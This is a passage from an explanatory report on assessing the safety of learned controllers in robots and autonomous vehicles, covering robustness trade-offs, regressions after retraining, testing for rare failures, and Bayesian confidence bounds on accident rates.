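The proof held in every case, but the robot performed worse as the rule became stricter. The table therefore shows that ruling out one failure by proof can introduce others. Total harm did not necessarily increase, because a failed scenario is one in which the robot did not manoeuvre correctly, which may or may not be dangerous.

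Under the two milder rules, the new failures happened only when the robot was moving forwards, close to the edge of the region the rule protected. Lechner and colleagues argue from a theorem about this kind of training that errors will tend to gather near that edge. If they are right, engineers know to test first in situations that just miss the conditions of the fix.

A second network on the same robot recognised gestures that switch the robot on and off. Adversarial training that allowed each colour value to change by 1 on the usual 0–255 scale did no visible harm. With changes of up to 2, the robot wrongly switched on or off 18 times in the seven test scenarios, compared with twice after ordinary training. These errors were spread across all the scenarios, so no single scenario was an obvious place to look for them.

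A follow-up paper, *Revisiting the Adversarial Robustness-Accuracy Tradeoff in Robot Learning* (Lechner, Amini and colleagues, 2022), tested 456 models to find out whether newer methods had solved the problem. In simulated driving on summer and winter roads, most networks with ordinary training completed all 200 runs without leaving the road. None could drive safely after strong adversarial training, although a larger network and a vision transformer (a newer type of image network) did better than the rest. All did worse on autumn roads, which were missing from the training data. For the laser-guided robot, no network with a proved safety rule reached the 80% accuracy that the robot appeared to need in the earlier experiments.

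Results for gesture recognition were more hopeful. The largest vision transformer, trained with an improved form of adversarial training, scored 88.9% on new images and 89.7% on deliberately altered ones. The best network with ordinary training scored 94.1% on new images but only 0.8% on altered ones. Lechner and colleagues still conclude that the loss of ordinary accuracy outweighs the benefit, though they suggest that larger models and combined methods may eventually close the gap. Whether losing about five percentage points is worthwhile depends on how often the robot will encounter altered images, which may be rarely if nobody is trying to fool it.

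### Regressions that averages conceal

A regression, or negative flip, is a case that the old system handled correctly and the new one gets wrong. *Regression-aware Continual Learning for Android Malware Detection* (2025) distinguishes regressions from a fall in average performance, because an update that breaks three cases and fixes three others leaves the average unchanged.

Li, Mao and colleagues (*ContinualDrive*, 2026) looked for regressions in two learned driving planners, which choose a path from data about surrounding objects. They treated one version of each planner as the version in service and retrained it on seven batches of recorded driving in sequence. They used four training methods, and ran each with two batch orders and a repeat of one order with a different random seed, for a total of 24 runs across the two planners. They then had the retrained planners drive through 56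 simulated 20-second scenarios.

None of the 24 retrained versions drove measurably better than the version it was meant to replace. For a planner called PlanTF, the 12 retrained versions together failed 146 scenarios that the original had passed, and passed 56 that it had failed. All 12 scored worse than the original when driving in simulation, although six looked better when the researchers only compared each planned path with the one the recorded driver took.

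The averages did not show how many individual outcomes changed. On scenarios from batches that PlanTF had already learned, later retraining turned 116 passes into failures and 117 failures into passes, a net gain of one. Some of these changes are noise that any retraining would produce. Two runs that differed only in their random seed had different outcomes on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios. An assessor needs to know the size of that noise before attributing a particular regression to a fix.

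The order of updates also mattered. With one training method, a batch labelled "stationary" sharply lowered the driving score of the other planner, Diffusion Planner. When that batch came last, the final score was 0.318, compared with 0.823 for the original planner. When it came earlier, the next batch largely reversed the drop. Mixing in a few hundred stored examples from each earlier batch prevented the drop, unless the "stationary" batch came first and there were no earlier examples to mix in.

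These updates added new data in bulk and did not target a known failure, so they may be weak evidence of how well a focused repair works. The researchers had also trained the "version in service" of PlanTF themselves. With 56 scenarios they could reliably detect only large changes, so they might have missed small improvements. But when they tested eight of the final planners on 630 scenarios, all eight scored below the original.

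Developers can try to forbid regressions. *An Experience Report on Regression-Free Repair of Deep Neural Network Model* (Nakagawa, Tokumoto and colleagues, 2025) describes an attempt at Fujitsu to repair a network that sorts pictures of cars into seven classes. The repair program looked for weights that influenced the mistakes but not the correct answers, then adjusted only those. The team tried 66 settings and ran each one ten times.

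For pictures of the fronts and backs of cars, Nakagawa and colleagues found a repair that caused no regressions in the group they were fixing, though it improved accuracy only slightly. For partly hidden cars, they could keep overall accuracy from falling, but some individual pictures still went from right to wrong. When they demanded no regressions on both the training and test pictures, the program typically repaired one picture or none. They warn that even then, nobody can guarantee that there are no regressions on pictures outside the tests.

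It would help if engineers could predict which cases a retrained model will get wrong. For language models, *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) reports that no universal signal predicts which individual cases will get worse after an update. If the same is true of driving, the company must rerun the old cases.

### Repairs that change less

A repair that leaves most of the controller's behaviour alone has fewer chances to break something. *AeroRSI* (2026), which concerns drones that navigate by camera and written instructions, describes how a controller trained only on repairs starts turning in places where it used to fly correctly if those repairs contain many turns. The remedy is to mix in examples of what the current controller does where it needs no repair, similar to the stored examples that protected Diffusion Planner.

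Kresse, Vertovec and colleagues (2026), in *Verification-Guided Safety-Repair of Learned Controllers*, went further by choosing a type of controller that allows exact local changes. The controller divides all the machine's possible states into cells and assigns one action to each. If a verifier finds that the machine might reach an unsafe state, the method first looks for a different action just before that point. Often that is too late, as when a car is already going too fast to stop, so the method works backwards until it finds a cell where a different action avoids the danger. It changes only the actions it needs to, then runs the verifier again, because a new action can take the machine into cells it didn't reach before.

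In a cruise-control problem, this method changed 8.2% of the controllers' behaviour on average. Retraining the same controllers until they passed verification changed 96.9%. The researchers had supplied both methods in advance with the states that make a collision unavoidable. When this method also had to compute those states, it changed 12.6%.

In another problem, a simulated car drove safely in all 1,000 test runs, but the verifier could not prove that it always would. Changing 39 cells made the proof possible. Those cells may have contained real failures too rare for the tests to find, or the verifier may have overestimated the range of places the car could reach.

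A proof of this kind shows that the subset condition holds within the model, because a system with no failures cannot have new ones. The proof covers only the modelled machine, however, and the method has so far worked on problems with few variables. It could suit the delivery vehicle's speed control, but it cannot yet repair a network that finds pedestrians in camera images.

### What to check after each fix

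Before retraining, the company should keep a runnable copy of the old version and decide what result would make it reject the new one. *Kintsugi* (2026), a system that improves robots by repairing explicit rules, accepts a repair only if it improves the target behaviour and passes tests that protect older behaviour. In one assembly task, it rejected candidate repairs that succeeded in all five trials of a focused test but left an older regression test at four out of five.

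The company should then run both versions through the same scenarios, with and without the monitor. The set should include:

- variants of type A that the company kept out of the retraining
- situations that just miss the conditions of the fix
- everything the old version handled correctly
- a group of scenarios that no retraining ever uses, which Li and colleagues also recommend

In each comparison, the company counts the scenarios where the result improved or got worse. If the fix made no difference, each change would be equally likely to be a gain or a loss. Two gains and no losses are therefore weak evidence, since two changes would go the same way half the time by chance. Retraining the new version with another random seed shows how many changes to expect from chance alone.

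The counts need weighting by how often each situation occurs and how likely the monitor is to catch the error. Suppose a fix to the delivery vehicle removes type A errors in 90 scenarios and introduces type B errors in 10 others, and all 100 scenarios are equally common. The vehicle now makes errors in 80 fewer scenarios. But if each scenario occurs once, the expected number of accidents rises from 4.5 to 5, because the monitor misses 5% of the type A errors and 50% of the type B errors.

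The monitor needs its own tests against the new controller's errors. The survey *Who Improves the Robot?* calls for joint checks whenever anyone changes the controller, the monitor or the backup. These checks cover missed detections, response delays and whether the backup can still recover. The company should also check for false alarms and stage errors to test any human supervisor. It should also compare the routes, speeds and weather in the planned service with those in its tests.

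Some of these comparisons have to happen on a real vehicle. Luo and colleagues put three versions of the driving model ReCogDrive in a full-size car and tested each five times with a pedestrian dummy on a closed track. The original got past the dummy safely once, and a second version, retrained on recorded scenes, did so four times. Further training of the second version halved its pedestrian collision rate in simulation, from 9.8% to 4.9%, but the resulting third version got past safely only twice on the track. Five trials each are too few to tell which retrained version is safer, but the results are a good reason not to rely on the simulation.

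A fix can pass every check and still introduce a failure too rare to have shown up. The company can separately calculate how confident it may be that the vehicle is no less safe than before ("Using earlier safe operation as evidence after a fix"). A fix can also pass its tests and then fail on the road, as the trouble with robotaxis and school buses suggests ("Releasing in stages and checking fixes in service").

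## Testing for rare failures

Test driving can provide evidence that a vehicle's accident rate is below a given limit, including accidents caused by failures nobody has found, but halving that limit doubles the driving required.

### What a run without accidents shows

Suppose every trip has the same chance p of an accident, and trips are independent. The chance of completing n trips without an accident is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit on p is the value at which such a clean record would happen only 5% of the time:

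(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

When p is small, (1 − p)ⁿ is almost exactly exp(−pn). Since exp(−3) is about 0.05, pn must be about 3, which gives the limit:

p ≈ 3/n

After 1,000 trips without an accident, the upper limit on the accident rate is 3 per 1,000 trips. The same rule applies to any kind of failure. The commercial truck software that Warner and colleagues tested had no collisions in 2,000 random simulations, but it could still collide in as many as one run in 670. To show that the assumptions behind a proof fail on at most 20 trips per million, engineers would have to check them on 150,000 trips and find no violation.

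Gross failure modes that happen often are the easiest to test for. Type A errors used to happen on 80 trips per million, so 37,500 trips without one would show, with 95% confidence, that they have become less frequent. For a failure mode that used to happen once per million trips, the company would need three million trips without that failure.

With its monitor and a clean fix for type A, the delivery vehicle has 10 accidents per million trips, though the company does not know this. To claim fewer than 25 per million, the company needs 120,000 trips without an accident (3 ÷ 0.000025). The claim is true, but the vehicle has only a 30% chance of completing that many trips without an accident. A longer test that allows some accidents gives a good vehicle a better chance:

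| Accidents allowed | Trips needed | Chance that this vehicle passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 120,000 | 30% |
| 1 | 190,000 | 43% |
| 2 | 252,000 | 54% |
| 5 | 421,000 | 75% |
| 16 | 972,000 | 98% |

In every row, a vehicle with exactly 25 accidents per million trips has a 5% chance of passing. The company has to choose a row before it starts testing. If it started with the first row and moved down a row after each accident, a bad vehicle would get several chances to pass.

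The test trips must also resemble those in service, and the vehicle must not change. Retraining resets n to zero unless the company can argue that earlier driving still counts ("Using earlier safe operation as evidence after a fix").

### How far a self-driving car would have to drive

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 RAND report by Kalra and Paddock, applies this reasoning to self-driving cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven in 2013. To show with 95% confidence that self-driving cars have a death rate no higher than this, a developer would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

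Even this is a best case. Cars exactly as safe as the average would cause about three deaths over that distance. To have an even chance of causing none, they would need to be more than four times as safe. Kalra and Paddock therefore also calculated the mileage for tests in which failures do happen:

| What the test has to show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate no higher than for human drivers, with no failures in the test | 275 million miles | 3.9 million | 1.6 million |
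| The rate itself, to within 20% | 8.8 billion | 125 million | 51 million |
| Rate lower than for human drivers, when it is really 20% lower | 11 billion | 161 million | 65 million |

The last row shows the miles needed for an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. For deaths, 5 billion miles would give only a 50% chance. If the cars were 5% safer instead of 20%, detecting the difference in deaths would take 215 billion miles.

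*Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (Chambers, 2025), a message to a mailing list for safety engineers, quotes an objection from Derek Jones, who asked why the fleet should have only 100 cars. If 100,000 cars each drove for an hour a day, 250 days a year, they would cover 8.8 billion miles in 14 years. Lorenzo Strigini replied that Kalra and Paddock were asking what a developer can show before regulators allow mass use. The public would already have faced the risk by the time a fleet that large produced the evidence.

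Chambers adds that complex systems never stay the same, and that changing one line of code or one network parameter invalidates a claim based on past operation. This is too strict for changes that clearly cannot affect safety. But nobody is likely to run a fleet for 14 years without a significant software update, so Jones's larger fleet does not solve the problem.

### Why testing alone cannot show very high reliability

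Some systems have to meet much lower failure limits than cars do. Civil aircraft, for example, are commonly required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours of flight. By the 3/n rule, showing this by testing would take three billion hours without a failure.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), considered a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour mission. Engineers would wait, on average, 1.1 million years to see a failure if they tested one copy, or 114 years if they tested 10,000 copies at once.

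Fixing bugs during testing doesn't shorten the testing time enough. In an experiment that Butler and Finelli analysed, removing bugs from a program cut its chance of failure per input from 98% to 0.08%. They calculated that if the trend continued, engineers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the aircraft standard. At ten inputs per second, finding the 23rd bug alone would take about 340,000 years.

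Systems that act rarely are an exception, if each test is quick. For a system that receives one input a month, Butler and Finelli calculate that tests lasting a tenth of a second each could cover enough inputs in 16 days. Emergency shutdown systems also act rarely, and their failure limits can be less strict. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues calculate in *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* that 4,602 test demands without a failure support 99% confidence in a limit of one failure per 1,000 demands. Engineers used such testing to support that limit for the protection software at Britain's Sizewell B nuclear reactor, though only after the reactor had received its licence.

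A car's controller makes many decisions every second, so this exception doesn't help it. Simulation can add test miles cheaply, but the developer then has to trust the simulator and the program that decides whether each run went well. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) observe in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…* that doubts about these tools then limit what the developer can claim, even if the number of tests no longer does.

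In their original argument, Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record should lead someone to expect. For an observer with no earlier opinion, they derived the chance that a system with t₀ hours of failure-free operation will run for another t hours without failing:

t₀ / (t₀ + t)

After 1,000 hours without a failure, the chance of another 1,000 is 50%, and the chance of a million is about 0.1%. An observer who wants a 50% chance of a billion failure-free hours must first see a billion. In another example, an observer sees only 1,000 failure-free hours and concludes that the system has a 50% chance of lasting a million more. That observer must have put the chance at about 46% before the test began, so the test barely changed the estimate.

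A developer's track record gives only limited assurance about its next system. If a development method has succeeded n times out of n, and the observer had no earlier opinion of it, the chance of success next time is (n + 1)/(n + 2). After ten successes, there is still about an 8% chance that the next system falls short. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that combining such evidence with testing supports stronger claims, but none as strong as one failure per billion hours.

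The 1993 argument is about what people can know before a system enters service, and a system may well be that reliable before anyone can show it. Most airliners have turned out to be extremely safe, which is an obvious objection, but Strigini answers in the mailing-list exchange that regulators can see this only in retrospect. When they certify a new type of aircraft, they still have to judge whether it will be one of the few that kill many passengers before anyone finds the design fault.

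The lowest failure probability that anyone can demonstrate depends on the system, the evidence and the testing budget. In 2011 Littlewood and Strigini rejected a common reading of the argument, that nobody can ever demonstrate a failure probability below one in 10,000 or 100,000.

### Starting from what an assessor already believes

Assessors already know something about a car before it goes on the road, and Bayesian inference lets them use that knowledge. They start with a prior, which gives the probability of each possible accident rate before the test, and update it with the test results. 95% confidence in a claim then means that the claim has a 95% probability of being true, given the prior and the results. In the 3/n rule, 95% confidence means only that a system with an accident rate at or above the limit would have at most a 5% chance of passing the test.

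An assessor can seldom justify a complete prior. When a record contains few failures or none, the details the assessor made up to complete the prior can largely determine the result. In conservative Bayesian inference, the assessor specifies only the few beliefs they can defend, then calculates the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with those beliefs would give.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) applied the method to Kalra and Paddock's question in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*. Suppose an assessor is 90% confident that a car is at least a hundred times safer than the average human driver, and wants 95% confidence that it is at least as safe as the average driver. The assessor has no opinion about how the remaining 10% of probability is spread.

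The most sceptical prior puts 90% of the probability at a hundredth of the human rate, the worst rate that still meets the goal. It puts the other 10% just above the human rate, where a car that fails the claim is most likely to have a clean record. The odds that the claim is true are then 9 to 1. Confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, so the evidence from driving has to multiply the odds by 19/9, or about 2.11.

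Each mile without a death is slightly more likely with the good car than with the bad one. After n such miles, the odds have grown by a factor of:

exp((1.09 × 10⁻⁸ − 1.09 × 10⁻¹⁰) × n)

This reaches 2.11 at 69 million miles, a quarter of the 275 million that Kalra and Paddock's method requires. Zhao and colleagues also calculated the distance for an assessor who starts out only 10% confident. The same formula gives the other rows below.

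| Confidence before driving that the car is 100 times safer | Miles without a death needed |
|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million |
| 50% | 273 million |
| 90% | 69 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Most of the final confidence in the 69-million-mile case comes from the prior. A car that just missed the human standard would have a 47% chance of driving that far without a death, so passing the test is only weak evidence that a car meets the standard.

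The distance also depends more on the assessor's 90% confidence than on the hundredfold goal. If the assessor is 90% confident that the car is only ten times safer than a human driver, the distance rises from 69 million miles to 76 million. If the assessor is 90% confident that it is twice as safe, the distance is 137 million miles, still half of Kalra and Paddock's figure.

With this method, a single death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. Zhao and colleagues assume that no car can do better than one death per 10¹⁵ miles, because a tyre or engine may fail. Once a death has occurred, the most sceptical prior places the 90% probability that the car is good at this nearly perfect rate. A death would be very unlikely at that rate, so it is strong evidence that the car is not good. Without a prior, one death raises the requirement from 275 million miles to about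 435 million.

The assessor can also never claim that the car is more than a hundred times safer than a human driver, however far it drives without a death, because the stated beliefs don't cover anything better. Which prior is most sceptical depends on the question. Zhao and colleagues show that a prior chosen to give the lowest confidence in a limit on the failure rate can be too optimistic for estimating the average failure rate.

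### Where the confidence could come from

Zhao and colleagues suggest that prior confidence could come from simulation, the record of similar systems, and verifying a safety monitor that runs on conventional code. Each can provide some support, but 90% confidence that a car is much safer than a human driver would be hard to defend.

Suppose the learned controller alone were as safe as a human driver. To make the car a hundred times safer, the monitor would have to prevent 99% of the deaths the controller would otherwise cause. The simulated monitor Terrosi and colleagues tested stopped at most 76% of crashes at the two training stages compared earlier, though a commercial monitor may do much better. A proof that the monitor's code is correct would not show that its sensors detect enough hazards.

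If n earlier models have all proved safe, and that track record is the only evidence, the estimated chance that the next model is safe is (n + 1)/(n + 2), which reaches 90% after eight models. Confirming that one earlier model was ten times safer than human drivers would take 2.75 billion miles without a death. An industry would need many years to build eight such records, and the next model would still have to resemble the earlier ones for the estimate to apply.

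A disengagement occurs when a safety driver takes over from the car. Zhao and colleagues advise against relying on a falling disengagement rate as evidence of safety, although this evidence is much easier to collect. Drivers sometimes take over unnecessarily, and they also miss dangers that happen to end without harm. Even if the long-term trend is good, the latest update may have made the car worse.

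The method is more useful when the claim is modest. Suppose the delivery company can justify 90% prior confidence that its vehicle has at most 10 accidents per million trips. It could then claim a limit of 25 per million after about 50,000 trips without an accident, instead of 120,000. Evidence for the prior could include simulation and earlier operation on the same routes, both of which a company can realistically collect.

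### Logs that leave out the kind of failure

A safety monitor can fail by missing a danger or by raising a false alarm, but a log may record only that it failed. Salako and Muhammad (2026) show in *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* that, without this detail, conservative Bayesian inference can give a dangerously optimistic answer, even though it always reports a worst case.

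In their example, the assessor is 90% confident that a monitor makes at most 1.09 errors per 10 billion decisions, counting both kinds. The assessor also assumes that neither kind is rarer than one in 10¹⁵ decisions. While the monitor has no failures, the level of detail in the log makes no difference. But suppose it fails once after about 900 billion correct decisions. To restore the 95% confidence that the assessor had before the failure, the monitor needs about this many further correct decisions:

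| What the log records | Further correct decisions needed |
|---|---|
| That a failure occurred | 10 billion |
| That a failure occurred, and which kind | 10 trillion |

If 10,000 vehicles each made ten decisions a second around the clock, they would take a little over a day to make 10 billion decisions and about three years to make 10 trillion.

Suppose the failure was a missed danger. Good monitors might meet the overall target by making almost no errors except false alarms, missing a danger only once in 10¹⁵ decisions. If so, a missed danger is strong evidence that this monitor is bad. The assessor's stated beliefs allow for good monitors of this kind, so the worst case has to include that possibility.

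If the log doesn't record the kind of failure, the calculation can compare only overall error rates. After such a long record without failures, the limit the assessor claims is barely above the target, so a monitor that meets the target and one that just exceeds the limit have nearly the same overall rate. One failure is therefore weak evidence of which monitor is being tested, and the assessor's confidence soon recovers. This result is conservative only for the information in the log, which omits the kind of failure.

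The thousandfold gap comes from that very long record. If the monitor had made only 69 million correct decisions before failing, the same formulas would give answers that differ by about 6%. The result is worse than a thousandfold gap if the assessor can set a minimum only for the overall error rate, and not for each kind of error. A single failure of a known kind then reduces the worst-case confidence to zero, and no amount of later success restores it.

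When a log omits the kind of failure, Salako and Muhammad recommend repeating the calculation for every possible combination and using the lowest result. For two failures, the possibilities are two missed dangers, two false alarms, or one of each. Recording the kind of failure when it happens is better but takes work, because if the monitor brakes and nothing happens, engineers have to reconstruct what would have happened without the braking to tell whether the alarm was false.

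Their analysis assumes that those judgements are correct and that decisions are independent. Decisions a tenth of a second apart are usually not independent, because a vehicle on an empty road may make thousands of easy ones in a row. When Salako and Muhammad allowed for doubt about independence, a longer clean record at first raised the worst-case confidence but eventually lowered it, because a long easy stretch can also produce a clean record.

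### Doubt about the argument itself

A safety argument can be wrong even when the statistical result it relies on is correct. The test routes may have been too easy, accidents may have gone unreported, or the hazard analysis may have missed something. *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2024) cites the Boeing 737 MAX and Fukushima as examples of approved safety assessments that were badly wrong.

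They include this doubt in a simple formula. Let L be the claimed limit on the probability of failure, c the assessor's confidence that the claim is true, and W the highest probability of failure that the assessor considers possible if it is false. Then:

expected probability of failure ≤ c × L + (1 − c) × W

Suppose an assessor is 99% confident that a system fails no more than once per billion uses, and believes the true rate is at worst one in 1,000. If the claim is right, the risk is at most one in a billion, which adds almost nothing to the total. The 1% chance that it is wrong adds up to 1% of one in 1,000, or one in 100,000. The limit on the expected risk is therefore about 10,000 times the claimed rate, and nearly all of it comes from the 1% doubt.

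| Change to the argument | Limit on expected failures per billion uses |
|---|---|
| None | 10,001 |
| Lower the claimed limit a thousandfold, to one in a trillion | 10,000 |
| Raise confidence from 99% to 99.9% | 1,001 |
| Lower the worst case from one in 1,000 to one in 10,000 | 1,001 |

Proving a failure rate a thousand times smaller barely changes the result. The developer would do better to look for mistakes in the argument, or to add an independent backup that limits how often the system can fail if the argument is wrong.

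The result depends on whether the assessor can defend a value for W. If the assessor cannot rule out a system that fails every time, W is 1, and a 1% doubt alone adds one in 100 to the expected risk. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues calculate that claiming an expected risk of one in 1,000 then requires 99.91% confidence that the true risk is below one in 10,000.

Operation without failures quickly makes very high failure rates unlikely, because a system that failed often would probably have failed already. Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues give the example of an expert who is 99% confident that a system fails on fewer than one demand in 2,000. The worst-case expected risk of failure per demand is about one in 95 before any testing and about one in 1,750 after 50 demands without a failure.

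As the failure-free record grows, the limit on expected risk approaches the claimed figure L but never falls below it. A lower L can therefore matter for a fleet that will operate for decades, even though it does little for the people who encounter the first vehicles. The developer can reduce those people's exposure by starting with a small fleet (see "Releasing in stages and checking fixes in service").

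Assessors have little data for choosing c. Littlewood and Strigini complained in 2011 that nobody was recording how often a "proved" property later turned out to be false. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini urge companies and regulators to study how often safety claims have been wrong, and by how much. Until they do, a figure such as 99% is largely a matter of judgement. In the example above, changing it to 98% would double the expected risk.

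## Using earlier safe operation as evidence after a fix

Suppose the delivery vehicle completed 50,000 trips without an accident before the fix. Its monitor stopped four type A errors on those trips, and the company then retrained the controller to remove them. By the 3/n rule, the old version's record supported a limit of 60 accidents per million trips, but strictly, the retrained version has no record yet.

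IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronic systems, accepts past operation as evidence only for an identical system under identical conditions. *Conservative Confidence Bounds in Safety, from Generalised Claims of Improvement* (Salako, Strigini and Zhao, 2021) describes this rule and argues that it is too harsh. A small change can ruin a system's reliability but rarely does, so the old record is still relevant, though somewhat less so, and it is difficult to work out how much less.

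Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced*, show that applying an assessor's beliefs about the old version to the new one is too optimistic, even if the new version is certain to be safer. Suppose the old version was equally likely to have 1,000 accidents per million trips or only 1. The fix would reduce a rate of 1,000 to 100 but leave a rate of 1 unchanged. The new version then completes 10,000 trips without an accident. An assessor who reused the old beliefs would now expect about 1 accident per million trips, because a rate of 1,000 would almost certainly have caused an accident by then. The correct figure is about 28, because the fix made the remaining danger harder to detect. A vehicle with a rate of 100 has a 37% chance of completing 10,000 trips without an accident.

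### Grounds for claiming an improvement

Confidence in improvement (φ) is the probability an assessor assigns to the changed system being at least as safe as the old one. Salako and colleagues describe six situations that could justify a high φ, and what could still make the changed system less safe in each.

| Ground for the claim | Why safety should be no worse | What could make the claim false |
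|---|---|---|
| Better development methods | A better process produced a replacement to the same specification | The replacement is an unusually poor product of a good process, or the old system was unusually good |
| Known defects removed | The failures those defects caused no longer happen | The fix introduced new defects |
| Protection added | An independent monitor stops some of the old failures | The added part causes failures of its own |
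| Harder test conditions | Tests had more of the situations that the hardware handles badly | Engineers chose the wrong situations, or the test software misrepresented them |
| Tests aimed at likely software faults | Tests had more of the situations where earlier software tended to fail | This software fails in different situations |
| Easier conditions of use | A product with a good record moves to a place with fewer difficult inputs | The product proves less reliable there, perhaps seriously so |

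In the last three rows, the system stays the same and only its conditions change. Suppose the delivery vehicle has 5 accidents per million ordinary trips and 500 per million trips in heavy rain. If a fifth of its test trips are in heavy rain, it has 104 accidents per million test trips (0.8 × 5 + 0.2 × 500). If 2% of its trips in service are in heavy rain, it has about 15 per million trips there. The comparison is valid only if rain is as dangerous in the tests as on the street, which would not be true if simulated rain blinded the sensors less than real rain does.

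The six grounds support two kinds of claim. Better development methods support the general claim that systems built the new way are usually safer than those built the old way. Removing a defect or adding a monitor supports a claim about one particular vehicle. The two kinds of claim can lead to very different levels of confidence, even though they sound alike.

### When more good experience lowers confidence

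Suppose the company replaces the vehicle's software with a product from a supplier whose systems are usually safer. An assessor is 90% confident that the old version has at most 1 accident per million trips, and equally confident that the new one does. The assessor is also 95% confident that the new version is an improvement. The company wants to claim that the new version has at most 100 accidents per million trips.

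Conservative Bayesian inference finds the least favourable set of possibilities that fits these beliefs. The table shows such a set and how the probabilities change as the old version completes more trips without an accident. The new version has not yet driven.

| Accidents per million trips: old version → new version | At the start | After 1 clean trip | After 50,000 | After 1 million | After 3 million |
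|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One on every trip → 1 | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 1 → 1 | 85% | 89.5% | 94.1% | 86.2% | 45.8% |
| Just over 100 → the same | 5% | 5.3% | under 0.1% | 0% | 0% |
| None → just over 100 | 5% | 5.3% | 5.8% | 13.8% | 54.2% |
| **Confidence that the new version meets the limit** | **90%** | **89.5%** | **94.1%** | **86.2%** | **45.8%** |

The first clean trip rules out the case where the old version crashes every time. Confidence in the new version dips slightly, because the new version was good in that case. The next 50,000 clean trips nearly eliminate the case where both versions miss the limit, so confidence rises. The main remaining cases are an old version that has 1 accident per million trips and an old version that has none. Millions of clean trips make the second case more likely, and confidence falls because the new version misses the limit in that case.

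Salako and colleagues found the same pattern in an example about cars and fatal accidents. With the same 90% and 95% beliefs, old experience helped most at about 460 million miles without a death, and further miles without a death reduced confidence. With a very short old record, the company needed more new driving than if it had ignored that record.

The assessor's stated beliefs don't rule out that a flawless old version makes its replacement dangerous, though Salako and colleagues expect readers to object that nobody believes this. Someone who knows only that systems of the new kind are usually better than systems of the old kind has not said which old systems are the exceptions, and these could easily be the safest ones. Salako and colleagues advise an assessor who gets an absurd worst case to look for a mistake, or for a justified belief that the assessor forgot to state. They also warn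 against picking whichever assumption gives the best result, which they call "an unethical and dangerous practice".

### Improvement however safe the old version was

*Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation* (Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini, 2022) identifies a belief, unconditional improvement, that prevents the fall. An assessor with this belief gives the same probability φ that the new version is no worse than the old one, even after learning the old version's exact accident rate, whatever that rate is. The table above violates this condition, because in it the new version is certain to be worse if the old one never has an accident.

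Suppose the old version has 1 accident per million trips. With φ at 95%, there is a 95% chance that the new version has 1 or fewer per million, and a 5% chance that it has more, perhaps just over 100. The same probabilities apply whatever the old version's accident rate is. Accident-free trips with the old version show which rates are likely for it, but they cannot change these probabilities, so they no longer count against the new version.

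Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues derived the lowest possible confidence that the new version meets its limit, assuming an unlimited number of clean trips with the old version:

confidence = φ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [φ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − φ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

The symbols have these meanings:

- φ is the confidence in improvement, however safe the old version was
- p is the limit the company wants to claim, as a probability of an accident per trip
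- ε (epsilon) is a stricter target, lower than p, which the assessor has some prior confidence that each version meets
- n is the number of trips the new version has completed without an accident

The formula assumes that neither version has had an accident, and that a version's trips are independent and equally likely to end in an accident. *The Unnecessity of Assuming Statistically Independent Tests in Bayesian Software Reliability Assessments* (Salako and Zhao, 2022) shows how an assessor of a single system can include doubts about independence.

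After unlimited clean trips, the assessor is sure that the old version is very safe. In the worst case consistent with the stated beliefs, its accident rate is exactly ε. The new version then has either the same rate, with probability φ, or a rate just above the limit p, with probability 1 − φ. A vehicle with rate ε completes n clean trips with probability (1 − ε)ⁿ, and one with rate p does so with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. Weighting these probabilities by φ and 1 − φ gives the formula.

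Suppose φ is 0.95, p is 1 in 10,000 and ε is 1 in a million. Before the new version has made any trips, n is 0, so both powers equal 1 and the confidence is 95%. After 10,000 clean trips, (1 − ε)ⁿ is 0.990 and (1 − p)ⁿ is 0.368, so the confidence is 0.9405 ÷ (0.9405 + 0.0184), or about 98%. After 30,000 clean trips, it is about 99.7%.

An assessor who ignored the old version would use the same formula, but with their prior confidence that the new version meets the stricter target in place of φ. A clean record from the old version can therefore do no more than replace that prior confidence with φ, which helps only if φ is higher. Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues expect that it often will be, because learned systems commonly miss their targets, while an added safety channel rarely does harm.

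| Starting point | No new trips | 10,000 clean new trips | 30,000 clean new trips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Old record ignored, 50% prior confidence in the new version | 50% | 72.9% | 95.1% |
| Unlimited old record, φ = 80% | 80% | 91.5% | 98.7% |
| Unlimited old record, φ = 95% | 95% | 98.1% | 99.7% |
| Unlimited old record, φ = 99% | 99% | 99.6% | 99.9% |

The first column shows that no amount of experience with the old version alone can raise the worst-case confidence above φ. If a regulator required 99% confidence and φ were 95%, the company would need about 16,700 clean trips with the new version. If φ were 99%, the company could in theory skip those trips, as Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues note. The whole claim would then depend on a judgement about the fix that had not been tested by driving.

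In practice, the record from before the fix will usually help less than the formula allows. The delivery vehicle had 14 accidents per million trips before the fix, so it had about an even chance of completing 50,000 trips without an accident and almost no chance of completing a million. Many companies also learn about a failure because it caused an accident, so their earlier record isn't accident-free. Salako and colleagues leave that case to later work. They add that restarting the assessment from scratch can also be too optimistic, because the failure may have disproved assumptions that the new assessment still relies on.

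### What an old trip is worth

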